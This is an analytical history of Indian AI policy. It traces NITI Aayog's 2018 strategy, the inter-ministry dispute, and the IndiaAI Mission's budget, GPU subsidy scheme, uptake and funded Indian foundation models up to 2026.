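# Indian AI policy from NITI Aayog's "AI for All" strategy (2018) to the IndiaAI Mission

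## What NITI Aayog proposed in 2018

India's first national strategy for artificial intelligence was a discussion paper, *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2018 by NITI Aayog, the central government's policy think tank, which was created in January 2015. The paper used the slogan "AI for All" and focused mainly on social uses of the technology, such as medical screening and advice to farmers. On 7 March 2024 the Cabinet approved a larger and rather different programme, the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore over five years. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs the mission, and computing power is its largest item of spending. The two plans still overlap, because NITI Aayog had already asked for a national AI computer in 2018 and the government still uses the old slogan.

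Indian budgets count in lakh (one hundred thousand) and crore (ten million), so ₹10,372 crore is about 104 billion rupees, or roughly $1.25 billion at the March 2024 exchange rate. Computing power for AI, usually called compute, comes mostly from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that engineers first designed for drawing images but that also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Developers need hundreds or thousands of GPUs to train a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The term "foundation model" dates from 2021. In 2018 the Indian government still thought of AI as a collection of separate tools, such as one for reading medical scans and another for forecasting crop yields.

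### Why the state should lead, and where

The strategy began with the 2018–19 budget speech, in which the finance minister told NITI Aayog to establish a national programme on AI. The think tank started trial projects with technology companies, consulted experts and wrote the paper with help from companies. It thanked Nvidia, Intel, IBM and McKinsey for their contributions, and singled out the consultancy Accenture, whose research supplied the headline estimate that AI could add 1.3 percentage points to India's annual growth rate by 2035.

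NITI Aayog based its argument for a public programme on market failure. Companies adopt AI where it raises revenue, which in India meant banks and, increasingly, factories. A study that NITI Aayog cited found that 19% of Indian manufacturers already used AI to a significant extent, the third-highest share in the world. But McKinsey had ranked 19 sectors by the value AI could create in them and placed agriculture in the bottom third, although agriculture employed about half of India's workers. When software makes a farmer better informed, much of the benefit goes to people who never pay the developer, so private firms will invest too little. NITI Aayog concluded that the state should lead wherever the social benefit exceeds the private return, and it picked five sectors on that basis.

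| Sector | Problem in 2018 | Example of AI in use or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Health | About 2,000 pathologists with cancer experience for over a million new cases a year | Screening for diabetic eye disease at remote camps, with Microsoft and Forus Health |
| Agriculture | 49% of the workforce producing 16% of GDP | Crop-yield forecasts with IBM in ten districts |
| Education | Only 47.8% of rural Class 5 pupils able to read a Class 2 text | Software in Andhra Pradesh that flagged about 19,500 likely dropouts in one district |
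| Smart cities | Rapid, often unplanned urban growth | Crowd monitoring and camera surveillance |
| Transport | 146,133 road deaths in 2015 | Driver assistance, since low wages made driverless cars uneconomic |

The evidence that such tools worked was thin. NITI Aayog reported that yields rose by 10% to 30% in a programme that texted sowing advice to more than 3,000 farmers, and that crime in the city of Surat fell by 27% after AI "safety systems" were introduced. It compared neither result with similar farms or cities, so weather, policing or chance could explain part of the changes.

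NITI Aayog also applied its own test for choosing sectors inconsistently. Health was the most popular field worldwide for investors in AI startups, with $2.5 billion of venture capital in five years, and NITI Aayog suggested in an appendix to the strategy that investors' favourites could be a good guide to where India should concentrate. That is close to the opposite of the market-failure argument. So far as NITI Aayog addressed this, it argued that Indian healthcare is a harder market than the global figures imply, because most private hospitals are in and around the larger cities and patients pay largely out of their own pockets.

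### Adapting other countries' technology

NITI Aayog named five barriers to wide use of AI: scarce expertise, a lack of usable data, high resource costs combined with low awareness, weak rules on privacy and security, and too little collaboration. By one count, India had 386 of the world's 22,000 AI researchers with doctorates, and leading researchers told NITI Aayog that fewer than 50 people in the country did serious work in the field. Indian AI startups raised $87 million in 2017, while Chinese ones raised more than $28 billion.

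Because of this weakness, the strategy's approach to technology was to "maximise the late-movers' advantage". India would take methods that others had already paid to develop and adapt them to its own languages, crops and clinics. Once an application worked in India, Indian companies could sell it to other developing countries with similar problems. NITI Aayog called this becoming the "AI Garage" for 40% of the world. For instance, a tuberculosis test refined in India might later be used in South-East Asia or Africa.

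However, adaptation was meant to allow time for original research. The ambitious research agenda included robotics, learning from small data sets and "General AI", or systems that can handle a wide range of tasks. One suggested "moonshot" project was advanced language software for Indian languages. Of the strategy's proposals, this is the closest to the Indian foundation models that the government now funds, but NITI Aayog presented it as one example of a worthwhile project and gave it no budget.

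### The proposed institutions

NITI Aayog proposed two kinds of research centre. Centres of Research Excellence (COREs), at leading institutes such as the Indian Institute of Science and the Indian Institutes of Technology, would pursue basic research at a cost of ₹50–100 crore each, or about $7–15 million at the time. International Centres for Transformational AI (ICTAIs) would turn that research into products for the five sectors. NITI Aayog estimated that each ICTAI would need ₹200–500 crore in seed funding over its first five years, and expected companies to provide part of it in return for a share of ownership. A central body with a private-sector majority on its management team would choose and oversee the ICTAIs, and the centres could shut down failing projects and move the money elsewhere. The number of centres was not fixed, but one ICTAI per sector would have required ₹1,000–2,500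 crore in seed funding, some of it private.

A third proposal, the National AI Marketplace, addressed the shortage of data. Large technology companies could buy data privately and employ specialists for every stage of development, while a startup had to do everything itself before it could sell anything. The marketplace would be a common platform with separate markets for raw data, data labelling and finished models. For example, a diagnostic clinic could sell its scans with patients' consent, a second firm could have people label the tumours in them, and a third could train a model on the labelled scans. Labelling would also create jobs for workers displaced by automation. NITI Aayog favoured a decentralised design based on blockchain, a shared ledger of transactions, and thought private operators were better equipped than the state to run it.

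The national computer appears in a one-page box in the research chapter. NITI Aayog called it AIRAWAT, for AI Research, Analytics and Knowledge Assimilation Platform, and proposed a capacity of 100 "AI petaflops", modelled on ABCI, Japan's public supercomputer for AI. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second, and "AI" here means that the calculations are done at low precision, which is enough for neural networks. On paper, about 800 of Nvidia's V100 chips, then its fastest for data centres, would have reached that capacity. A high-speed academic network would link the machine to every CORE and ICTAI. Startups could also use the machine, mainly for work on farming and health. The box credits Nvidia, which had a commercial interest in the idea.

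So compute was part of the plan from the start, but it was secondary. NITI Aayog gave conflicting accounts of how scarce it was. In one chapter it said the cost and shortage of computing infrastructure drove Indian startups to register abroad, but in an appendix it described computing resources as a commodity easily available from several vendors and said the remaining difficulty was data. It accordingly gave the marketplace about a dozen pages and the computer only one, which didn't include a price.

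### Ethics, and an early critique

NITI Aayog based its ethics chapter on the then-common framework of fairness, accountability and transparency. It argued that algorithms are not neutral, since existing data may carry old prejudices, and proposed looking for bias one application at a time. On transparency, it wanted explanations of how a system reaches decisions and saw little point in publishing code that few clients could read. On privacy, it proposed relying on the data protection law that a committee under Justice Srikrishna was working on, supplemented by sector-specific rules and industry self-regulation.

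The strategy's proposals on accountability were more specific and favoured developers. A developer whose product caused harm would be liable only for negligence, and one who had taken proper steps to design, test and monitor the product would have legal protection. If several parties were at fault, each would pay only its share of the damages. Nobody could sue over a harm that had not yet happened. NITI Aayog based this approach on aviation, where investigators look for the component that failed to prevent another accident. Aviation also has regulators who can ground an aircraft, but the strategy did not propose a body with that power over AI.

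The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, responded on 13 June 2018. In *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, Abraham, Hickok and colleagues (2018) welcomed the strategy as a step towards a full policy, but objected that it omitted manufacturing, services and defence and paid no attention to people with disabilities. The market-failure argument can explain the omission of manufacturing, since manufacturers were adopting AI without help. The omission of defence and disability is harder to explain, because defence is the textbook case of a good that markets undersupply, and technology for disabled people seems to meet NITI Aayog's test as easily as advice to farmers does.

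Abraham and colleagues were more worried about surveillance. In its chapter on cities, NITI Aayog had recommended systems that monitor people's movements and social media to predict disturbances, which they considered at odds with constitutional due process and the requirement of reasonable suspicion. They also disliked the description of India as an ideal "test-bed". The country had no comprehensive privacy law, they pointed out, so its citizens would become test subjects for technologies whose effects nobody knew. They also called for kill switches in all AI systems that move physically and a human in the loop wherever there were significant risks to safety or human rights, neither of which NITI Aayog had recommended.

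Abraham and colleagues unfairly criticised the privacy section for not discussing data minimisation, the rule that an organisation should collect only the data it needs. NITI Aayog had endorsed that principle by name. Their criticism about remedies is stronger, because the strategy offered people no clear route to redress when a system harmed them. They did not discuss AIRAWAT, and their call for more spending on infrastructure referred to digitised data, connectivity, rural electricity and decent roads.

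### What the 2021 papers added

Abraham and colleagues also complained that NITI Aayog had not called for public comments. In July 2020, NITI Aayog released a working draft on responsible AI for discussion. Mohandas, Basu and Tandon (2020), also writing for the Centre for Internet and Society, called the draft "a significant statement of intent" in *Comments on NITI AAYOG Working Document*. The final version came in two parts.

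Part 1, NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India* (2021), appeared in February and tied AI ethics to the Indian Constitution. Its method was to take the ways in which AI systems go wrong and match them to rights that Indians already have, among them equality before the law, freedom from discrimination, and privacy, which the Supreme Court treats as part of the right to life. Seven principles followed:

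- safety and reliability
- equality
- inclusivity and non-discrimination
- privacy and security
- transparency
- accountability
- protection of "positive human values"

NITI Aayog illustrated the approach with India's public health insurance scheme, which uses AI to flag suspicious claims from hospitals. Because a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient, a flag never stops treatment. Investigators look into the case, and only the payment to the hospital is delayed. NITI Aayog also published a checklist for developers, which included setting up a channel for complaints, measuring error rates for different groups of people and letting humans step in where the potential harm is high. This partly addressed the objections of 2018, but a legal gap remained because Parliament had still not passed a data protection bill.

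*Approach Document for India*, Part 2 (Satish and Syal, August 2021), addressed enforcement. It proposed that regulation should be stricter where harm was more likely, that regulators should first try out risky systems in controlled settings, and that industry could regulate itself where the risk was low. Government bodies buying AI would have to require responsible practices from their suppliers. A new Council for Ethics and Technology would advise the regulators of each sector. These proposals were advice from a think tank and had no legal force.

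The risks in these documents are mostly those of ordinary software making decisions about people: bias, opacity, wrongful exclusion from benefits, leaks of personal data and lost jobs. NITI Aayog did warn in 2018 that hackers might disrupt the infrastructure of a whole connected city, and in 2021 it added deliberate tampering with AI systems, political profiling and propaganda. Neither the strategy nor Part 1 discusses loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, or catastrophic misuse, such as help in making biological weapons. The 2018 strategy defines superintelligence in one sentence, as AI that surpasses human intelligence, and notes that experts thought even general AI was a long way off. Part 1 is explicitly limited to "narrow" AI, and the wider implications of general or superintelligent systems "are not considered". Yet NITI Aayog listed general AI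 among the subjects it wanted Indian centres to research, and it was prepared to fund work towards such systems.

### The missing budget

NITI Aayog deliberately left execution and finance out of the 2018 strategy, saying both needed wider consultation. It gave a price range for each centre but did not specify the number of centres, the total cost or a timetable. Nor did it name a ministry to run the centres or build AIRAWAT. It said only that the recommendations would need "a significant budgetary allocation", on top of existing digital and startup schemes. These omissions made the paper easy to welcome but left the hardest decisions to whoever had to find the money, and this soon led to a fight within the government.

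## Why the plan stalled and what the Cabinet approved instead, 2019 to March 2024

In May 2019 NITI Aayog asked the Cabinet for the money that its 2018 strategy had left out. Business Today's *Niti Aayog pushes for Rs 7,500-crore proposal for AI platform, research institutes* (2019) reported that the request was for ₹7,500 crore to pay for the AIRAWAT computer, five COREs and 20 ICTAIs, the centres for turning research into products. At the strategy's prices, the 20 ICTAIs would need at least ₹4,000 crore in seed money, part of it from companies, so they were probably the largest cost in the plan.

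### Two plans for one programme

MeitY already had its own plan for a national AI centre, an online AI portal, and trial projects in health and education. In 2018 it had set up four panels, which studied a national data platform, training, research, and legal and ethical questions about AI. *Indian government intervenes in battle over AI roles* (Hunt, 2019) put the plan's cost at ₹400 crore, while Electronics For You's *Finance Ministry Finally Clears NITI Aayog's Rs 7,000 Cr AI Plan* put it at ₹470–480 crore. Either figure was less than a fifteenth of what NITI Aayog wanted. The finance ministry's expenditure finance committee, which examines large schemes before they reach the Cabinet, told the two bodies to explain the gap.

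MeitY and NITI Aayog also argued over jurisdiction. At a meeting of ministries around August 2019, MeitY officials complained that NITI Aayog's plan overlapped with their own work. A NITI Aayog official replied, according to Electronics B2B, that the AI mission could not be the monopoly of a single ministry. Both had a reasonable claim, since the finance minister had given the job to NITI Aayog, but MeitY regularly runs programmes and NITI Aayog, a think tank, seldom does.

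By September NITI Aayog seemed to have won control of the programme. The expenditure committee had cleared ₹7,000 crore for the period to 2024–25, and an official quoted by Analytics India Magazine expected NITI Aayog to be the "line ministry", the body in charge, with Cabinet approval to follow soon. But by 1 November the government had set up another committee to settle who would do what. K. VijayRaghavan, the Principal Scientific Adviser, chaired it, and its members included the chief executive of NITI Aayog and the top civil servants of MeitY and the Department of Science and Technology. A senior NITI Aayog official said there was no tension between NITI Aayog and MeitY, but the need for a committee suggests otherwise.

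In 2020 the government decided that MeitY would run the mission and NITI Aayog would help with planning, according to Communications Today's *MeitY to implement AI mission, while Niti Aayog will help in planning*. MeitY, which had earlier offered to do the job for about ₹400 crore, then began to draft a new proposal with a budget "close" to NITI Aayog's, or roughly ₹7,000 crore. That September the planning minister told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that MeitY was handling the draft Cabinet note, which was still "under examination" (*National strategy on artificial intelligence*, 2020).

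The Cabinet did not approve a national AI mission until March 2024. The dispute explains the delay up to 2020, but not the next three years, when one ministry was in charge. The pandemic probably made a new scheme of this size harder to fund, though that is a guess. In the meantime, MeitY ran a smaller National Program on AI. In 2023 IndiaAI, the ministry's AI initiative, listed the program's four parts as a data management office, a national AI centre, training and responsible AI. These are close to the subjects of the 2018 panels, so for several years India's program was much closer to MeitY's plan than to NITI Aayog's.

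### What became of AIRAWAT and the centres

In January 2020, NITI Aayog's *AIRAWAT* proposed one central computer that the state would pay for and a leading academic institution would host.

NITI Aayog considered three cheaper-looking alternatives to AIRAWAT, its proposed computer, and rejected them all. India's existing supercomputers were already full and had been built for scientific simulation. Small machines at many sites would repeat the cost of buildings and staff, and none could handle a large project. Renting from private cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft raised worries about sharing data and made costs hard to predict, so NITI Aayog thought it suitable only for small jobs. It argued that the state should treat AIRAWAT as a public good, like UPI, the payments system that Indian banks share. Setup would take six months once the money was approved. NITI Aayog again gave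 no price, leaving that to the bidding, but it noted that Japan had raised $172 million for ABCI, the computer on which AIRAWAT was modelled.

It also overstated the machine's power, claiming that more than 100 AI petaflops would exceed the country's top 20 supercomputers combined and put India on a par with Europe and Japan. But the usual rankings count high-precision petaflops, and ABCI had 37 of those to its 550 AI petaflops. At that ratio, 100 AI petaflops would equal about 7 high-precision petaflops, roughly the combined peak of India's two largest machines at the time. The planned machine would also have had less than a fifth of ABCI's AI petaflops.

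MeitY eventually built an AIRAWAT at the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a state research body in Pune. It has 640 GPUs and a capacity of 200 AI petaflops, double the figure in the 2018 strategy. In May 2023 it entered the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers in 75th place, BW Businessworld reported. By November 2024 it had fallen to 136th, according to a list given to the Parliament of India. In April 2025 the Press Information Bureau, the government's news service, still called it a proof of concept that the government could expand to 790 AI petaflops.

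NITI Aayog received the computer it had proposed about five years earlier. By then it was small compared with the fastest supercomputers, which had more than 30,000 GPUs, and Indian companies wanted to train language models of a kind hardly mentioned in the 2018 strategy.

The centres fared worse. In the February 2023 budget speech, the finance minister announced three AI centres of excellence at leading educational institutions. A MeitY expert group then planned each centre as a non-profit company attached to a university, with smaller institutions and companies as partners. Government funding would last five years, and each centre would have to cover half its own costs within three years and all of them within five. That is a demanding target for an institution that is also supposed to do basic research. In October 2024 the Ministry of Education announced the three centres, for health,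 agriculture and sustainable cities, with ₹990 crore in total. They are the closest thing to the ICTAIs that India has funded, but there are three instead of 20 and they are outside the IndiaAI Mission.

### Why compute moved to the front

The finance minister announced those centres two months after ChatGPT's public release. This was the government's first AI announcement since the release, and it followed the 2018 pattern of research institutes working on health, farming and other social problems. The government shifted its focus to compute later that year.

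Officials gave two main reasons for it. One was that Indian startups and researchers could not get enough computing power. IndBiz's *Govt considering proposal to set up 25K GPUs* (2023) reported that startups, larger companies and well-known chief executives had been petitioning the government to invest because compute in India was scarce and expensive. Many were renting it abroad. Inc42's *Govt To Support Development Of AI Chips Under Semicon India Initiative* reported that on 13 October 2023 Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then junior minister at MeitY, promised a public-private project that would create "substantial" GPU capacity for startups and researchers.

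Chandrasekhar was speaking as seven MeitY expert groups handed in their report on IndiaAI. The group on compute recommended 24,500 GPUs at 17 sites:

| Tier | Sites | GPUs for training | GPUs for running finished models |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end, for large language models | 1 | 10,000 | none |
| Mid-range, one site per region | 4 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Edge, for smaller users | 12 | 1,500 | 6,000 |

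The group that made this recommendation included people from firms that hoped to sell compute or use it at a subsidised price. A former head of C-DAC chaired it, and its members came from Intel, Oracle and the chatbot companies Yellow.ai and Haptik, among others. Another member, Vivek Raghavan, co-founded the language-model company Sarvam AI that same year. The group may well have been right about the shortage, but its figure for how much compute the state should buy was not an independent estimate of demand.

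The group's work also gave inconsistent figures for total capacity, with 6,000 AI petaflops in the summary and 80,000 in the chapter itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, relied on the summary's figure when it judged that the plan "seems inadequate to build large models".

The other official reason was independence from foreign technology. The Cabinet's announcement, on the prime minister's website PMIndia, said the mission would "ensure the tech sovereignty of India", and MeitY's own release, the Press Information Bureau's *Cabinet Approves Over Rs 10,300 Crore for IndiaAI Mission* (2024), used the phrase "technological self-reliance". The argument was partly old, since NITI Aayog had said in 2020 that a home-built facility would ease worries about data privacy and teach Indians to build more of them. The plan to pay for Indian foundation models as well was new.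 The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, linked the language of sovereignty to a wider push for manufacturing in India, including semiconductors. Subsidised GPUs do little for self-reliance in hardware, however, because Nvidia had about 88% of the GPU market by industry estimates, and a large public purchase would mostly buy American chips.

By early October 2023, MeitY was already debating a cluster of 25,000 GPUs, at a cost of ₹8,000–10,000 crore. Narendra Modi announced an AI mission that December, at an international AI summit in New Delhi, and this is sometimes treated as the start of the policy. He said the mission would establish computing power in India for startups and innovators, and would promote AI in farming, health and education. His announcement gave the plan political weight and a public commitment, which may be why it reached the Cabinet within three months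 when its predecessor never got there.

The remaining explanations come mostly from observers and vary in quality. The most convincing is the release of ChatGPT. It can't have been enough by itself, given the budget that followed, but it clearly influenced the expert group, which designed its largest tier for language models and "GPTs" and tabulated the computing power that went into GPT-3, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's LLaMA. None of those systems existed in 2018, when NITI Aayog described its computer as a tool for researchers and for startups in farming and health.

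Sam Altman's visit to Delhi in June 2023 does not adequately explain why the Cabinet approved a $1.25 billion programme. During the visit, a venture capitalist asked Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether a small Indian team with $10 million could build a serious foundation model. Altman answered that it was hopeless to compete with OpenAI on training such models, and that Indians should try anyway. C. P. Gurnani, then chief executive of the IT company Tech Mahindra, publicly accepted the challenge. The exchange embarrassed people in the industry and came four months before the expert report, so it may have helped those who were already asking for money. But the Cabinet's announcement did not mention the exchange, which concerned a startup with less than a hundredth of the programme's budget.

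The evidence for a chip shortage is stronger. In January 2024 buyers were waiting 12 to 18 months for Nvidia's GPUs, according to Rediff's *India AI Programme*. Such a long wait strengthens the case for the state to pool demand, because a startup with a small order is unlikely to be served early. It also means that computers will not arrive soon after the money is approved.

The timing of American export controls doesn't match that of the shortage, though the two are often mentioned together. The rules of October 2022 and October 2023 were aimed mainly at China and did not require a licence to ship AI chips to India. Washington first proposed to cap India's purchases in January 2025, ten months after the Cabinet approved the mission. Indian officials may reasonably have feared such a cap earlier, but that is speculation.

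The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT changed what people thought a national AI programme was for, and Indian companies then told a receptive MeitY that they lacked the computing hardware they needed. The ministry could build on an unfinished proposal for a national AI computer that it had held since 2020.

### What the Cabinet approved

On 7 March 2024 the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with seven parts and an allowance for overheads. MeitY later gave the breakdown in a written answer to the Rajya Sabha, *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024).

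| Part of the mission | ₹ crore | Share | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4,563.36 | 44.0% | 10,000 or more GPUs, through public-private partnership |
| Innovation Centre | 1,971.37 | 19.0% | Indian foundation models, general and specialised |
| Startup finance | 1,942.50 | 18.7% | Funding from first idea to commercial product |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% | University courses, and AI labs in smaller cities |
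| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% | Tools for problems that ministries and states put forward |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% | One platform for non-personal data |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% | Responsible-AI projects, tools, checklists and guidelines |
| Overheads | 102.69 | 1.0% | Administration and contingencies |

The total is close to what MeitY had expected to pay for GPUs alone. The ministry seems to have cut the hardware and spread the money over the other parts, since the target fell from 24,500 GPUs to 10,000. The new target is exactly the size of the expert group's top tier, which suggests the number came from there, though no official has said so.

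The Carnegie Endowment called the new target conservative, noting that Meta alone would soon have computing power equal to 600,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It also cited the computing power OpenAI needed to train GPT-3, but this is a poor example because 10,000 H100s, each running at a realistic 400 trillion calculations per second, could repeat that training run in about a day. They could repeat the much larger run for PaLM 2 in about three weeks. Both estimates require the chips to be in one place and working on one job, and the Cabinet did not promise either condition.

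The mission's budget is 48% larger in rupees than the ₹7,000 crore cleared in 2019, but only about 15% larger in real terms, because consumer prices in India rose by more than a quarter in between. The plan's contents changed much more than its size. NITI Aayog had wanted 25 research and application centres with a computer to serve them. The mission has no such network, and it budgets less than a sixth as much for applications as for compute. The Innovation Centre resembles a CORE in that the government planned it as a leading academic institution, but its main job is to develop foundation models, which had been at most one suggested "moonshot" in 2018.

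The two plans also differed on who should own the machines. NITI Aayog had wanted a single public computer. Chandrasekhar said in January 2024 that the new capacity would be split between private data centres and C-DAC, and in August MeitY invited companies to offer AI computing as a cloud service. This was close to the option NITI Aayog had rejected four years earlier.

Some of the older plan survived under new names. The mission's data platform and its marketplace for ready-made models resemble the National AI Marketplace of 2018, and the checklists in its Safe and Trusted AI component resemble the one NITI Aayog published in 2021. That component received about $2.5 million, while compute received roughly 223 times as much.

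The government also kept using the 2018 slogan. MeitY gave its breakdown of the budget in reply to Rajani Ashokrao Patil, a member of the upper house, who had asked in December 2024 how much of the money each part of the mission had used. The ministry listed allocations but no spending figures, and began its reply by saying that the government "emphasizes the concept of 'AI for All'".

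## What the mission has built and spent, March 2024 to late 2026

By 31 December 2025, nearly 22 months after the Cabinet's approval, MeitY had spent ₹276 crore on the IndiaAI Mission, or 2.7% of the five-year budget, according to *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), a report to Parliament by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. Yet by March 2026 the ministry reported a pool of 38,231 GPUs, almost four times its target. The pool could grow this large on so little spending because the ministry has bought hardly any GPUs itself. Private companies buy them and rent them out, and the government pays part of the rent for users it has approved.

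### How the compute scheme works

MeitY called for bids in August 2024, and each bidder quoted an hourly price for every type of chip it could supply. Ten companies passed the first round in January 2025, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta. They offered Nvidia's H100 and H200 as well as chips from AMD, Intel and Amazon, according to the ministry's National e-Governance Division (NeGD, 2025). The lowest bid for each type of chip, which officials call L1, sets the price. The lowest bidder joins the scheme first, and the others can join by matching that price.

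Startups, small firms, researchers, universities and government bodies can then apply for GPU time through an online portal. As Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* explained, the government covers 40% of the price for most approved projects with a coupon, and the user pays the rest. Developers of foundation models get better terms.

Ministers usually quote a price of ₹65 an hour (roughly 75 US cents), which is close to the average bid after subsidy. The average L1 (lowest-bid) price after three rounds was nearly ₹115, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), and a 40% subsidy reduces that to ₹69. But prices varied widely by chip. Before subsidy, Intel's Gaudi 2 cost ₹57 an hour, while the H100, which most developers of large models would want, cost about ₹140, or about ₹84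 after subsidy. siliconindia's *IndiaAI Mission Powers Ahead with Subsidised GPUs, Indigenous Models & Skill Push* correctly described ₹65 as the average. The Press Information Bureau was less careful in February 2026, describing more than 38,000 "high-end GPUs" as available at that price.

### From 10,000 GPUs to 38,231

The first round passed the target of 10,000 GPUs with 18,693, of which 12,896 were H100s. In May 2025 the ministry added 15,916 from a second round. NeGD (2025) put the new total at 34,333, after the first round's figure was reduced slightly. The total had reached 38,231 by March 2026, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026).

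These totals include GPUs that companies had promised but not yet installed. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission* reported that about half of the pool's roughly 34,000 GPUs were in place in mid-2025. The auction may have widened this gap, because a company could set the price for everyone before it had the hardware. Cyfuture made the lowest bid in every category it entered in the second round, but had installed 4% of its GPUs by mid-2025.

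Members of Parliament repeatedly asked when the GPUs would arrive. Patil's question in the Rajya Sabha in December 2024 also asked for a timeline, and MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025) answered another question about the delivery schedule. In February 2026, when the ministry was advertising 38,000 GPUs, members of the standing committee were still asking why it was late in procuring the promised 10,000.

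The government also plans to own some machines. Its targets include a state-owned cluster of 3,000 GPUs, and in August 2026 it told Parliament that it had ordered a system of about 1,100 petaflops for a government data centre in Delhi. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reported the order but not the number of chips. If the figure is in AI petaflops, about 1,100 H100s could supply it. The Delhi system is the part of the scheme closest to the single public computer that NITI Aayog proposed in 2018, and has about 11 times the capacity.

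### How much of the pool is in use

In July 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, that the mission had supported 237 projects and sanctioned 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The full pool of 38,231 GPUs, running day and night, could supply that many hours in about ten days, and even 17,000 GPUs could do so in about 23 days.

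Vaishnaw's GPU-hour total for 237 projects probably leaves out the largest users, so it doesn't show that the pool has been almost idle. Sarvam AI received 4,096 H100s from Yotta, and Outlook Business put the bill at ₹246.71 crore. At ₹140 an hour, this would buy about 176 lakh GPU-hours, enough to run all 4,096 chips for six months. Sarvam's allocation alone therefore appears to be nearly twice Vaishnaw's total. The total could include Sarvam only if each H100 cost at least ₹265 an hour, almost double the L1 price. With Sarvam's hours added, the approved work comes to about 29 days of the full pool's output, and counting the other model developers would raise it further.

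A senior government official gave better evidence of weak demand in October 2026, telling Business Standard, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." Low uptake is awkward for a scheme justified mainly by a shortage of compute, and it supports the doubts about the 2023 expert group's estimate of demand. Slow installation may have put off some users, and others may have found it easier to pay for access to a finished model than to train their own.

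Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 came from government bodies, 46 from startups and small firms, and 27 from researchers, according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026).

The providers had bought hardware that too few people were renting, and they asked for permission to sell GPU time abroad at commercial rates. Officials agreed and also changed the terms of the latest bidding round, for another 10,000 GPUs. The government will buy five years of GPU time from the winners and allocate it as applications arrive, which moves the risk of weak demand from the companies to the state.

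That could cost more than the mission's entire compute budget of ₹4,563 crore. Ten thousand GPUs running for five years supply 438 million GPU-hours, which at ₹115 each would cost about ₹5,040 crore. A long contract should bring a discount, and user fees will presumably recover part of the cost, but only if people use the GPUs. Five years of use would also run past the mission's planned end in March 2029.

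### The Indian models

The Cabinet set aside money for Indian foundation models in March 2024, but MeitY did not call for proposals until 30 January 2025. Ten days earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, which nearly matched OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time and had reportedly cost far less to develop. Vaishnaw compared India's new pool of GPUs with the 2,000 or so that DeepSeek had used, and said that DeepSeek's models would soon run on Indian servers.

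The decision to fund Indian models came ten months before DeepSeek's success, so DeepSeek can't explain it. DeepSeek probably sped up the call for proposals, though, and it made the policy easier to defend because it had apparently done, with a modest number of chips, what Sam Altman had called hopeless.

The ministry received more than 500 proposals. It chose Sarvam first, then three more companies in May 2025. Aryan's *Govt picks 8 more startups to build indigenous LLMs, sectoral SLMs* reported that it added eight developers in September. These included BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, and Tech Mahindra, whose former chief executive had publicly accepted Altman's challenge. By July 2026 the ministry had selected 20 proposals, 12 for large models and eight for small ones, which meets its target of 15 to 20. The developers keep the intellectual property.

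The size of a model is usually given in parameters, the numbers that it adjusts during training.

| Developer | Plan or product | Launched by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | Language models of 30 and 105 billion parameters | Both |
| Soket AI | Open-source model of 120 billion parameters, for defence, health and education | Not among the launches announced in August |
| Gnani AI | Voice model of 14 billion parameters | A speech-to-speech model |
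| Gan AI | Multilingual model of 70 billion parameters, for generating speech | Not among the launches announced in August |
| BharatGen | Multilingual foundation models | Yes |
| Avataar AI | Video generation | Yes |
| Chariot | Language and speech models | Yes, on 26 November |

Sarvam's larger model has more than 100 billion parameters, which meets another of the mission's targets. But size is a poor measure of quality, and the ministers' replies to Parliament, as ANI reported them, gave model names and parameter counts without any test scores.

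Compute was probably not Sarvam's main constraint. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million GPU-hours to train V3, the 671-billion-parameter model on which it built R1. If the estimate above is right, Sarvam's allocation was about six times that. This comparison overstates Sarvam's advantage, because DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, while Sarvam's allocation had to cover everything. Even so, 4,096 H100s for six months is a lot of computing power for a 105-billion-parameter model.

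The Chariot-1 models are a better example of research aimed at Indian needs. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most systems that split text into tokens are trained mainly on English, and they break Hindi or Tamil into many small pieces. Since companies charge by the token, the same sentence can cost more in Tamil than in English. Chariot's method, IndicShift, maps 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto 350 shared letters. For instance, the Hindi and Bengali letters for "ka" look different but represent the same sound, so a model can treat them alike and apply what it learns in one language to the other.

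Chariot says that IndicShift needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens for Indian text than OpenAI's system and improves performance on Indian languages by 5% to 8% with the same compute, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Chariot also trains three sizes of model together, which it reports is 62% faster than training them separately. These efficiency gains are useful, but they do not show how the finished models compare with foreign ones, and the IANS report gives neither the models' sizes nor their benchmark scores. The ministry described Chariot as one of the first four teams it selected, but the four announced in 2025 did not include that name, so Chariot is probably one of them renamed.

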